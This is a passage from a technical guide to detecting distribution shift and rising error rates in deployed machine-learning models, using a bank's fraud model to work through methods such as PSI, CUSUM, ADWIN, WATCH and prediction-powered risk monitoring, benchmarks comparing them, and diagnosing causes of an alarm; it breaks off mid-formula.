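Companies often use the population stability index (PSI) instead, which measures the size of a change rather than its statistical significance. To compute it, they divide a feature's range into bins and add up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the bins. A common rule treats a value above 0.2 as drift. If a feature used to fall equally into two bins, the split would have to shift to roughly 72% and 28% to exceed that threshold. The rule avoids alarms about tiny differences, but the size of a change in the inputs doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does.

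### Estimating errors from confidence

Several methods try to detect only the changes that make a model less accurate. One of them, Garg and colleagues' average thresholded confidence, can measure confidence as the probability the model assigns to its top answer. Engineers choose a threshold t so that, on past cases with known outcomes, the share with confidence below t equals the model's error rate. They then estimate the error rate on new cases as the share with confidence below t.

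The fraud model makes 600 errors in 100,000 payments, so the bank sets a threshold t just above the 600 lowest confidence scores. If 900 of today's 100,000 payments fall below t, the estimated error rate is 0.9%. The method assumes only that the number of payments below t will continue to match the number of errors, not that those payments are the ones the model got wrong. A new type of fraud that the model lets through with high confidence would break this match, because it would add errors without adding payments below t.

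Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct in a simple setting with two features. One feature always separates the two classes, the other is only correlated with the right answer, and only that correlation changes. If the range of the reliable feature's values also narrows, the method overestimates accuracy.

In experiments with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the new pictures differed in natural ways, for example because other researchers had collected them. The best competing method was off by 5.8 points. The errors were much larger when the new pictures showed subtypes absent from the training data, as when a model that has learned "dog" from some breeds has to recognise others. On four datasets of this kind, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 21 to 29 points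 for the best competing methods. A new kind of fraud is more like these unfamiliar subtypes than like a fresh set of photographs.

### Training a second model to predict errors

An operator can also train a second model to predict where the deployed one goes wrong. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, who work at J.P. Morgan, combine such an error estimator with a test that an operator can check after every new case:

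1. **Train the estimator.** Using cases with known outcomes, engineers train it to predict the size of the deployed model's error from the inputs.
2. **Choose two thresholds.** On other labelled cases, they choose one threshold that defines a high true error and one above which the estimator flags a case. They consider only pairs for which at most 20% of flagged cases have a low true error, and choose the pair that catches the most high-error cases.
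3. **Count flagged cases.** In use, the system tracks the share of all cases so far that the estimator has flagged. It subtracts the share of wrongly flagged cases from step 2 and a margin for chance.
4. **Compare.** The system raises an alarm if the result exceeds the share of correctly flagged cases from step 2, plus another margin and any increase the operator is willing to tolerate.

Suppose the bank defines error as the gap between its model's fraud probability and the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 otherwise). Among 100,000 labelled payments, the estimator flags 2,000, of which 1,600 have a high error and 400 do not. It now flags 3,000 in every 100,000. If the margins are 400 and 200, the system subtracts the 400 false flags and the first margin from 3,000, which leaves 2,200. It compares this with 1,800, the original 1,600 plus the second margin, and raises an alarm because 2,200 is greater.

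The margins account for repeated checking. An ordinary test at the 5% level, run every day, would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Amoukou and colleagues instead use a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once with a chosen probability. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below a level set in advance, however long the monitoring lasts.

This guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common than they were in step 2. If all 1,000 of the bank's additional flagged payments had low errors, the model would be no worse, but the alarm would still sound. In the researchers' experiments, the assumption held in only about half of the shifts. In the rest, the increase in wrongly flagged cases was often below one percentage point of cases. That is small for many models, but one percentage point of the bank's payments is 1,000 a day, enough to set off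 the false alarm above.

The test also averages over the whole monitoring period, so a late change takes longer to detect. If the rate stays at 2,000 flagged payments per 100,000 for 100 days and then jumps to 3,000, the average takes another 100 days to reach 2,500.

The estimator does not have to be very accurate, because it only needs to separate high errors from low ones. In experiments on four datasets about house prices, bike rentals, credit and health, the estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. The method still caught 83% of the shifts that the same test would have detected with true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which tracked the average predicted error, caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

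The researchers also trained models on 2014 census data from individual American states to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and years. The method caught 48% of the shifts that increased the error rate by any amount, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false.

### Looking for models that disagree

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree on familiar cases, where the data constrain their answers, and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. An increase in disagreement can therefore indicate that the deployed model is receiving cases unlike those it was trained on.

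*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method developed for uses such as hospital monitoring, which tests for this without retraining any models. The deployed model is a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case. The average of these outputs gives the official prediction, and random draws from the range give alternatives.

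To calibrate the monitor, the system takes a random batch of m past cases and draws K alternative sets of predictions for it. It records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the official predictions:

φ = the largest of the K values of (number of differing predictions) / m.

Calculating φ many times when nothing has changed shows how much it normally varies. In use, the system calculates φ for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the result exceeds, say, 90% of the earlier values. For example, if 90% of past batches of 50 cases had at most eight disagreements, a new batch with 12 would cause an alarm.

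The reasoning assumes no concept shift, meaning that the correct rule has not changed. If the correct rule is also among the alternatives that fit the past data, then when the deployed model makes more errors, at least that alternative disagrees with it more often than before. But more disagreement does not prove that there are more errors, because the alternative that disagrees may be the one that is wrong.

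Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which more disagreement between models would prove more errors. The disagreement must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, and ε is an upper limit on the models' error on old cases. However, no shift can meet this condition, because the rate at which two fixed models disagree cannot change by more than the total variation distance. The proven limit on false alarms therefore applies when no well-fitting alternative disagrees with the deployed model more than before, which does not cover every case where the deployed model is as accurate as ever.

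The proofs also cover only an ideal version that searches every model that fits past data well enough, whereas the actual system samples a limited number of alternatives. Even the ideal version can fail if the deployed model was poor from the start. Alternatives may then disagree with it so often on old cases that the highest disagreement rate on new cases is no greater, and collecting more data does not help.

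### False alarms and missed shifts

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with older methods on three shifts known to make models less accurate. The first shift came from applying a heart-disease model to patients from other hospitals, the second from using a new collection of small photographs, and the third from using tissue images from other hospitals. The table shows how often each method detected the shift from 50 unlabelled cases, testing at the 10% significance level. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, trains new models to differ from the deployed one on each batch.

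| Method | Heart patients | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier that tells old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The classifier was the best method on heart patients and the worst on photographs, where its alarm rate was below the 10% expected by chance. The disagreement methods were more consistent across the three shifts, although D3M's results on heart patients varied widely between runs (standard deviation 33 percentage points).

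Because every shift in the table was harmful, a method could score well by raising alarms too readily. Amoukou and colleagues tested Detectron on a health dataset in which the first 1,300 cases contained no shift. On batches of 1,000 cases, all 1,493 alarms it raised in 1,700 trials were false. On larger batches that included shifted cases, it caught 96% to 98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues' own method caught 40% to 74% of the harmful shifts, and 2% to 4% of its alarms were false. Detectron might still be the better choice for an operator who can check alarms easily, but not for one whose staff would soon start to ignore them.

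D3M did better on a harmless change. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then applied it to later half-years. The model's accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups that included more and more older patients, accuracy fell clearly and all the methods detected the change. In all these comparisons, researchers were testing their own methods, so an operator should repeat them on local data before relying on the figures.

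Solozobov examined a longer period, using 1.37 million loans that the American lender Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans predicted which borrowers would default. The study compared each later year with 2008 on four measures: the PSI of the model's scores, the PSI of the inputs, the uncertainty of the predictions and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for confidence.

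To imitate pure concept shift, Solozobov reversed the recorded outcomes of 3% to 25% of loans and left the inputs unchanged. None of the four measures moved in any year. As the paper acknowledges, measures that ignore outcomes could not have moved, so the test only checks the software. Solozobov reports the same result for a set of online payments, and cites a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues which also found that detectors without labels miss concept shift unless the inputs change too.

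The loan data also show how ordinary change can leave a combined alert unable to signal further change. With no artificial changes, the alert reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there until 2018. Borrowers and lending standards had changed a great deal since 2008, but the alert doesn't measure how much worse the model had become. From 2012, all four measures were above their thresholds, so the combined score could not rise further when Solozobov added random noise to borrowers' incomes and debts. The separate measures still responded, but some responses were misleading. In the 2013 data, the noise raised both PSI values but lowered the uncertainty and confidence measures, which made the model look healthier on those two. The experiment was a deliberate stress test, and a lender that regularly updated its model and reference data would see fewer permanent alerts.

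### Acting on an alarm and on silence

An alarm from unlabelled data is a good reason to inspect the data pipeline and then pay for some labels. The pipeline comes first because faults there often cause sudden changes and are usually quick to check. For example, a software update may have started recording amounts in cents instead of euros, or a supplier may have stopped filling in a field. Engineers should repair such a fault, because retraining would only fit the model to the faulty data.

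If the data are sound, labels can show whether the change matters. Suppose the bank uses the classifier that tells old payments from new ones to find the payments most typical of today. From the payments that the fraud model let through, it picks 200 of these and another 200 at random, and phones the cardholders. Only about 0.3% of the payments that the model lets through are normally fraudulent, so each group should contain at most one or two frauds. If the first group contains 20, the bank has found a new type of fraud weeks before most of the disputes arrive. It can't use that group alone to estimate the overall fraud rate, because it chose those payments for being unusual.

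Without an alarm, the bank knows only that the measures it watches have changed no more than chance would explain. Suppose criminals begin making 500 fraudulent payments a day that match honest ones on every recorded feature. No test in this section would detect the change, and about 22,500 of these frauds would go through in the 45 days before the first disputes settle. The bank therefore needs to keep phoning randomly chosen cardholders even on days without an alarm. In 1,000 such calls about payments the model let through, it would expect to find about eight frauds instead of the usual three.

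## Detecting a rise in errors when labels are few or late

Finding eight frauds in 1,000 calls instead of the usual three could be chance. If the true rate has not changed, about 1.2% of such batches will contain eight or more, so a bank that keeps repeating the calls will eventually get one. It therefore needs a rule for deciding when a rise in errors is real as labels accumulate. As Bayram and colleagues point out, tests based on errors react only to changes that affect the model's performance, but they depend on feedback arriving quickly.

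### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The bank's holdback releases about 20 randomly chosen blocked payments a day. Normally about 30% of them prove legitimate, so the model was wrong to block them. Suppose this share rises to 45% while the model still blocks 1,000 payments a day. It then wrongly blocks 450 payments a day instead of 300.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, dates from the 1950s. For each new label, the bank calculates how much more likely that label would be if the share were 45% than if it were 30%, and takes the logarithm. This gives two possible increments:

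ln(0.45 / 0.30) = +0.405 for a legitimate payment
ln(0.55 / 0.70) = −0.241 for a fraudulent one.

The bank adds the increments to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + increment), starting from S₀ = 0.

It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Two legitimate payments followed by a fraudulent one take the total to 0.405, 0.811 and 0.570. The total falls by an average of 0.047 per label while the share is 30%, so it keeps returning to zero, and rises by an average of 0.050 per label when the share is 45%. Because the total cannot fall below zero, months of good performance do not delay a later alarm.

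The threshold h determines how often false alarms occur. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that the average number of labels before a false alarm is at least e^h. With h at 7, this minimum is 1,097 labels, or 55 days at 20 labels a day. The true average is usually higher. The bank can estimate it by simulating the test with a constant share of 30%, and may find that a lower threshold still keeps false alarms rare enough.

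The delay in detecting a real change is roughly h divided by the average increment after the change, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. Here the delay is 7 / 0.0498, or about 141 labels, which take seven days to collect. A more sophisticated test could not detect the change much sooner with the same labels. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) cites a proof by Moustakides that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any test with the same average time to a false alarm.

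The delay therefore depends mainly on how much evidence each observation carries. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to find the point where a language model starts to make things up. The researchers estimate that each token (a word or part of a word) carries about 3.5 units of evidence on the scale used above, 70 times as much as one of the bank's labels, so the theoretical minimum delay is only one or two tokens.

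Small changes take far longer to detect. If the share rises from 30% to 35%, a third of the earlier increase, a CUSUM designed for that change needs about 1,210 labels, or 61 days. The CUSUM designed for 45% would be even slower, because its total falls on average unless the share exceeds about 37%. At 35%, it might not raise an alarm for a very long time. A bank that wants to detect both sizes of change can run two versions side by side, but it will get more false alarms.

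### The wait for labels

The bank counts a released payment as legitimate if nobody disputes it within 45 days. Because of this wait, an alarm that needs 141 labels comes about 52 days after the change instead of seven. By then the model has wrongly blocked about 7,800 more payments than usual.

Most of this delay comes from waiting for disputes, so releasing 40 payments a day instead of 20 would save only three or four days. Phoning the cardholders behind 20 random blocked payments a day would cut the total delay from 52 days to about seven, and 100 calls a day would cut it to a day or two. Some customers give wrong answers on the phone, so the bank would have to measure the normal share from calls rather than disputes.

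The bank should wait until all of a day's payments have settled before it uses any of their labels, because using each label as soon as it arrives biases the result. Suppose half of all disputes arrive within 20 days. About 14 of the 20 payments released on a given day are fraudulent, so after 20 days the bank has about seven labels, all of them "fraud". Feeding those labels into CUSUM would hold the total near zero even if wrongful blocks had become much more common. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes the general form of this mistake, which is to measure loss only on the cases whose labels are known.

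If the bank replaces its model every month, today's labels also apply to predictions from a version it has already retired. Continuous re-evaluation partly solves this problem. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) explains that each updated model makes a new prediction for the cases still waiting for labels. When a label arrives, the bank can score the current version as well as the original one. But the payment is still 45 days old, so the score does not measure how the current version handles this week's fraud.

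Whether the delay matters depends on how long the change lasts. An alarm on day 52 comes too late to stop a fraud tactic that disappears after 30 days, but it leaves ten months to respond to one that lasts a year. *When Does Oversampling Help?* treats the effect on learning methods of the ratio between the delay and the duration of the change as an open question, and notes that most adaptive methods assume labels arrive immediately. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework* cites a 2022 review which found that the combination of late and incomplete labels had been studied the least. *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Weigert Cassales and colleagues, 2026) has since tested the main types of detector under such conditions.

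### When the normal or new error rate is unknown

CUSUM requires the bank to specify both the normal share of wrongful blocks and the share it wants to detect, but ADWIN (adaptive windowing) requires neither. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to keep a window of recent results that grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change.

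After each new label, ADWIN considers the ways of splitting the window into an older part and a newer one. Let n₀ and n₁ be the number of labels in the two parts, n their sum, and μ₀ and μ₁ their averages. ADWIN drops the oldest data if, for any split,

|μ₀ − μ₁| ≥ ε_cut.

In the simplest version of the method, the threshold is

ε_cut = √( (1 / 2m) × ln(4n / δ) ), where m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

δ limits the chance of a false cut at each step. ADWIN repeats the check until no split exceeds its threshold. What remains in the window then gives an estimate of the current error rate. Checking every split of a long window would be slow, so practical versions group old results into buckets of increasing size. According to *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*, they store only the sum and variance for each bucket.

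Suppose the bank's window holds 1,000 labels with a legitimate share of 30%, the share then rises to 45%, and δ is 0.1%. The difference of 15 percentage points exceeds the threshold after about 530 new labels, or 27 days, compared with 141 labels for CUSUM. The false-alarm guarantees are not identical, but most of the extra delay comes from not specifying the two rates in advance.

The simpler Drift Detection Method (DDM) assumes that a learner's error rate should fall or stay level as the learner processes more cases from an unchanging source. DDM records the lowest error rate so far and uses the binomial distribution to test whether the current rate is higher than chance would explain. A moderate rise triggers a warning, and a larger one counts as drift.

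A variant called EDDM tracks the number of cases between successive errors instead. It adds two standard deviations to the average gap and compares the result with its highest value so far. A fall below 95% of that value is a warning, and below 90% counts as drift. Khan and Sadaoui recommend EDDM for gradual changes and DDM for sudden ones, but warn that noise can easily cause false alarms in EDDM.

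### Checking after every label

An operator who checks the results every day has many chances to see an unusual one, so the monitor again needs the limits of a confidence sequence, which all hold at once. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) use such limits to monitor true errors in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They argue that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts and that continuous checking should not raise its false-alarm rate.

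Their method, now called supervised risk monitoring, asks whether the model's average risk since monitoring began has exceeded its earlier risk by more than an agreed tolerance. It works as follows:

1. **Measure the normal risk.** From n₀ past labels, the operator calculates the average loss and adds a margin w₀ to get an upper limit, U₀.
2. **Track the current risk.** After each new batch of labels, the operator calculates the average loss so far and subtracts a margin wₜ to get a lower limit, Lₜ. The margins form a confidence sequence.
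3. **Compare.** The monitor raises an alarm when Lₜ > U₀ + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

If the first limit fails with probability at most δ_S and the second with probability at most δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. For a loss between 0 and 1, the first margin can be √(ln(1/δ_S) / (2n₀)).

Suppose the bank has 2,000 settled holdback labels with a legitimate share of 30%. With δ_S at 5%, w₀ is 2.7 percentage points. If the bank tolerates an increase of five points, the alarm sounds when the lower limit on the current share passes 37.7%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an approximation for how long the alarm takes to sound. If the share is 45% from the first day of monitoring, δ_T is also 5% and the bank has tuned the margins for a change of this size,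 the alarm needs about 335 labels, or 17 days.

Supervised risk monitoring is slower than CUSUM, but its guarantee is stronger. It limits the chance that a false alarm ever occurs, whereas CUSUM limits only how often false alarms occur on average, so they will occur eventually. Supervised risk monitoring also requires no assumption about how the data change.

Like the error-estimator test in the last section, this method averages over the whole monitoring period, so it is slow to detect a late change. The bank could restart the monitor every month, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

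Other tests look for a change that starts at an unknown time. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents one that can monitor a model's loss. Its average detection delay varies inversely with the size of the rise in loss, so small increases take longest to detect, as with CUSUM.

### Finding out what kind of shift it is

An alarm about rising errors does not identify their cause. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that also helps distinguish concept shift from covariate shift.

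WATCH gives each labelled case a score for how unusual it is. For the bank, this could be the gap between the model's fraud probability and the true outcome. WATCH then compares the score with earlier ones and calculates a p-value, the share of scores at least as large as the new one. If 50 of 1,000 scores are at least as large, p is 0.05. While nothing changes, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the model starts making larger errors, small p-values become more common.

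To combine the p-values, WATCH tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with €1 and bets that the pattern has changed. A bet on small p-values multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, so a p of 0.05 turns €1 into €1.45 and a p of 0.95 turns it into €0.55. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the money does not grow on average (such a fair process is called a martingale). Ville's theorem then implies that the chance of the money ever reaching c times the starting amount is at most 1/c, so a monitor that raises an alarm at €100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

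A test like this would also respond to harmless changes in the inputs, so WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current ones. Prinster and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, WATCH compares them mainly with earlier young adults, whose risk the model already predicts well. If the new patients are much older than any in the earlier data, WATCH has no similar cases to compare them with, and the scores will look unusual. If a new strain makes children severely ill, the ages stay the same but the outcomes change.

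A second martingale watches only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts to adjust the weights. The two monitors together suggest a diagnosis:

| Inputs-only monitor | Main monitor | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift that weighting can correct |
| Change | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift |

This diagnosis can be wrong when two shifts happen together. If criminals invent a new fraud that uses a new type of merchant, both monitors may respond, and the bank would conclude that only the inputs had changed. The main monitor's guarantee also assumes that the weights are correct, so an alarm may mean only that WATCH estimated them badly. Early versions of the paper omitted a condition from the central theorem, which Prinster and colleagues have since added. The condition holds for the covariate-shift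 test that WATCH uses.

In an experiment with medical-spending data, researchers changed the mix of cases without making predictions less reliable. An unweighted martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH did not. On three datasets with concept shift, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. Both methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The unweighted martingale was as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of weighting is fewer unnecessary alarms.

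The advantage was smaller when the researchers limited only the average time to a false alarm, as CUSUM does. WATCH then needed 102 to 156 cases, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's version for this purpose needed 111 to 193. On one dataset there was almost no difference. All these figures count labelled cases. At the bank, 116 labels would take six days to collect, after the usual 45-day wait.

### Getting more from a few labels

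The bank has only 20 true labels a day for blocked payments, but it has the inputs of all 1,000. A second model could guess the outcome of each one. Zhang and colleagues' method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, combines such guesses with true labels and corrects for the guesses' average error.

At each step, it estimates the risk as

R̂ = η × (average proxy loss on unlabelled cases) + (average true loss on labelled cases) − η × (average proxy loss on labelled cases).

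The proxy loss is the loss the model would have if the second model's predictions were correct, and η sets how much weight those predictions receive. Suppose η is 1 and the second model predicts that 72% of the unlabelled blocked payments are fraudulent. On the labelled ones, it predicts 74% but the true share is 70%, so it overestimates by four points. The corrected estimate is 72 − 4 = 68%.

Over 30 days, the bank collects 600 labels, and another 29,400 blocked payments remain unlabelled. The labels alone give an estimate that 70% of blocks are correct, with a 95% margin of error of 3.7 percentage points either way. If the second model is right 90% of the time and mistakes fraud for honest payments as often as the reverse, adding its predictions reduces the margin to about 2.6 points, roughly what 1,200 labels alone would give. The number of labelled cases still limits the precision, because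 the bank can measure the second model's errors only on those cases.

A poor second model can make matters worse. If its guesses were unrelated to the truth, giving them full weight would widen the margin to about 5.2 points. Zhang and colleagues show that the best weight is

η = Cov(true loss, proxy loss) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(proxy loss)),

where n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled cases. This approaches zero when the guesses contain no information. In the example it is about 0.75, which narrows the margin slightly further, to 2.4 points. The monitor has to estimate η from earlier data, because choosing it from the current batch could bias the result.

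As in supervised risk monitoring, the alarm sounds when a lower limit on the running risk exceeds an upper limit on the normal risk plus the tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the guesses are. However, the corrected estimates can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and the margins have to allow for this, so detection is faster only if the guesses reduce the variance enough to make up for the wider range.

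In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than the 1% in the WATCH experiments. They first made photographs noisier until a classifier's risk exceeded the limit and then gave a small language model questions it could not answer. The table shows the approximate step at which each method raised an alarm.

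| Test | Risk exceeded the limit | True labels only | With proxy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Harder questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

Proxy labels cut the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the photograph test. On the questions, the alarm came earlier when the guesses came from a better model. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, it came at about step 450. With a weak model of 3 billion parameters, it came at step 528 when the guesses had full weight, about the same as with true labels alone, and at step 509 when the monitor adjusted the weight.

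The labelled cases must be a random sample of the same current cases that the second model labels. If investigators choose the 600 payments that look most suspicious, the second model's errors on those payments may differ from its errors on the rest, which would make the correction wrong. Correcting today's guesses with labels from payments made 45 days ago causes the same problem. If a new scam has fooled the second model for the past month, the old labels won't reveal that error, and the estimate will miss the scam. The bank has to match labels with unlabelled payments from the same days, so the old labels give a more precise estimate only of the risk 45 days ago. To estimate the current risk, the bank can get labels for current payments by phone.

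### Detectors compared on known changes

In most real data, nobody knows exactly when a change occurred, so it is hard to tell whether a detector was right. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) solved this by adding known changes to real data. They used seven datasets and shuffled the cases to remove any existing changes. From a random point in each run onward, they applied one of four alterations: removing cases with high values of one feature, reordering the features, making one outcome rarer, or relabelling one outcome as another. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within a set time after the change.

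The researchers compared 14 methods in 50 runs for each dataset and type of change. For each dataset, they chose the methods' settings using the other six, so that no method was tuned on its test data. The table gives the average ranks of six methods for sudden changes, where 1 is best. The ranks are based on F1, which here combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes detected.

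| Change | SEED | STEPD | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM | ABCD(X), inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High values removed | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Features reordered | 2.7 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 1.0 |
| One outcome rarer | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 13.1 |
| One outcome relabelled | 1.1 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 13.1 |

SEED and STEPD performed most consistently. SEED is a relative of ADWIN, and STEPD tests whether the recent error rate differs from the earlier one. Much of STEPD's success came from careful tuning. ABCD(X), which uses only the inputs, was the best method when features changed places but almost useless when one outcome replaced another. Relabelling an outcome is a pure concept shift, so that failure is expected given the limits on label-free detection. Most methods also did worse when the change was gradual.

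The proof that CUSUM is optimal assumes that the operator knows the error rates before and after the change. The benchmark's general settings could not provide those rates, so CUSUM's modest ranks don't contradict the proof. A bank that has measured its normal error rate and decided which increase it cares about comes closer to meeting the assumption. Ranks also don't show how large the differences between methods were.

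Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that their tests assume immediate labels and that shuffling removes patterns over time, such as weekly and seasonal cycles. The ranking is therefore a weak guide for the bank, which gets its labels late and sees fraud rise every December.

### Whether drift detection is well posed

A more basic objection is that it may be impossible to verify whether a detector is right. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that drift detection is an ill-posed problem.

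They first argue that because a detector compares samples from two periods, its result depends on where one period ends and the other begins. In their example, the average of a measurement rises in steps from 0 to 10. If a detector splits the data in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by only about 5, and neither half matches the situation at the start or the end. A later split describes the present better but the past worse. Nobody can choose the right split without knowing how the process changed.

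Operators can rarely check an alarm, because real data do not come with a record of when drift occurred. Researchers often show instead that a model becomes more accurate when it retrains after each alarm, but this does not prove that the alarms were right. A detector that raised alarms at random would also cause frequent retraining on recent data, which often improves accuracy on its own.

Gower-Winter and colleagues then tested whether detectors were needed. On 11 real or partly real data streams, they compared simple models that reset after an alarm with several more powerful methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees. The most consistent method was an adaptive random forest, which uses drift detectors to replace its weaker trees. It was followed closely by a forest that updated continuously without a detector and an ordinary random forest that retrained at regular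 intervals on all past data.

The continuously updated forests could learn from each label immediately, while the ordinary ones had to wait for the next scheduled retraining. When the researchers made all the forests wait, the adaptive forest's accuracy on a large forest-cover dataset fell from 89.4% to 69.7%. An ordinary forest was now the most accurate forest on all 11 streams. The best version kept all past data on eight streams and only recent data on the other three. However, simpler methods that could still learn from each label immediately were more accurate than either ordinary forest on three of the 11 streams.

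When labels are plentiful and retraining is cheap, these results are good evidence against using a detector only to decide when to retrain. The evidence is weaker for a bank that gets 20 holdback labels a day, because every method in the experiment eventually received a true label for every case. The researchers also measured only the accuracy of the resulting models, but an operator may need an alarm to find a broken data feed, warn customers or stop using a model. Scheduled retraining could hide the underlying problem.

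Cerqueira and colleagues partly address the second objection by adding a known change in their benchmark, so that each alarm can be checked against it. This does not establish that the artificial changes resemble real ones.

Risk monitoring avoids more of the problem because it does not try to establish whether "drift" has occurred. Supervised risk monitoring tests whether the average loss since a stated date exceeds a stated limit. The result still depends on the date, but the operator chooses that date openly and can check an alarm by collecting more labels from the same period. Gower-Winter and colleagues still see a use for drift detection. They want it to identify where and how the data have changed, which would help an operator decide what to do.

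## From an alarm to a response

When the bank's monitor shows that wrongful blocks have risen from 30% to 45% of all blocks, retraining the model is only one possible response. The bank has to find the cause first, because the cause determines which response will help.

### Finding the cause

As with an alarm from unlabelled data, engineers should start with the data pipeline, where many faults leave traces in the records. For example, a join adds a merchant's details to each payment by matching merchant numbers in two tables. If a supplier changes the format of its numbers, the matches fail and the merchant fields stay blank. A log of failed joins shows this within minutes, and the age of each stored table shows whether the last update ran.

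Next, the bank should check whether the way it labels payments has changed. Suppose someone shortens the 45-day wait for disputes to 20 days, by which time only about half have arrived. Of 20 released payments, the bank would recognise only seven of the 14 frauds and count the other 13 payments as legitimate. The recorded share of wrongful blocks would jump from 30% to 65% although nothing else had changed. Applying the same definition to old and new payments removes this effect.

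If the inputs and labels are sound, the bank can look for the group of cases where errors have increased. Suppose errors have risen from 600 to 900 a day, and 280 of the additional 300 involve payments to travel agencies. The bank then knows where to collect more labels. It should confirm the finding on new cases, because a search through many groups will find some where errors rose by chance.

The last step is to judge which kind of shift best fits the evidence. WATCH's pair of monitors gives a first indication, and the scores of labelled payments can give another. Suppose 10% of payments with a score of 10% used to be fraudulent. Under covariate shift, that share should stay roughly the same. If fraud has doubled through label shift, the odds of fraud double at every score, and the share rises to about 18%. If the share rises sharply for travel agencies but not elsewhere, concept shift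 is more likely.

### Separating changed customers from faulty data

A change in the population and a fault in the data can look identical. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls because people are listening less, more of them will probably leave. But if it falls because a failed join has replaced some users' activity with zeros, their behaviour hasn't changed.

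Existing methods for estimating accuracy without current labels usually assume one of these causes. Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble current ones, which suits a changed population. Optimal transport matches current cases with old ones and copies the old labels, which suits a data fault that leaves the outcomes unchanged. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each method's estimate of the F1 score was from the true value:

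| Actual cause | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When a method assumed the wrong cause, its estimate was worse than one that assumed no change. Neither method did better than that baseline when both causes were present.

Leest and colleagues' alternative is to reproduce both changes on old cases whose outcomes are known:

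1. **Identify the faults.** Engineers use pipeline records, such as failed joins, the age of stored data and software versions, to see how the preparation of the inputs has changed.
2. **Recreate them.** If age is now missing from 60% of records, the system deletes it from the same share of old records and fills the gaps as the live pipeline does. If activity data are a week out of date, it replaces the old values with those from a week earlier.
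3. **Recreate the population.** The system weights the old cases to match the current mix of users, relying only on data that the faults have not affected.
4. **Run the model.** Comparing its predictions with the known outcomes gives an estimate of current performance.
5. **Remove one fault and repeat.** The difference is the estimated benefit of repairing that fault.

In symbols, the benefit of repairing fault j is

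τⱼ = V(G, M without j) − V(G, M),

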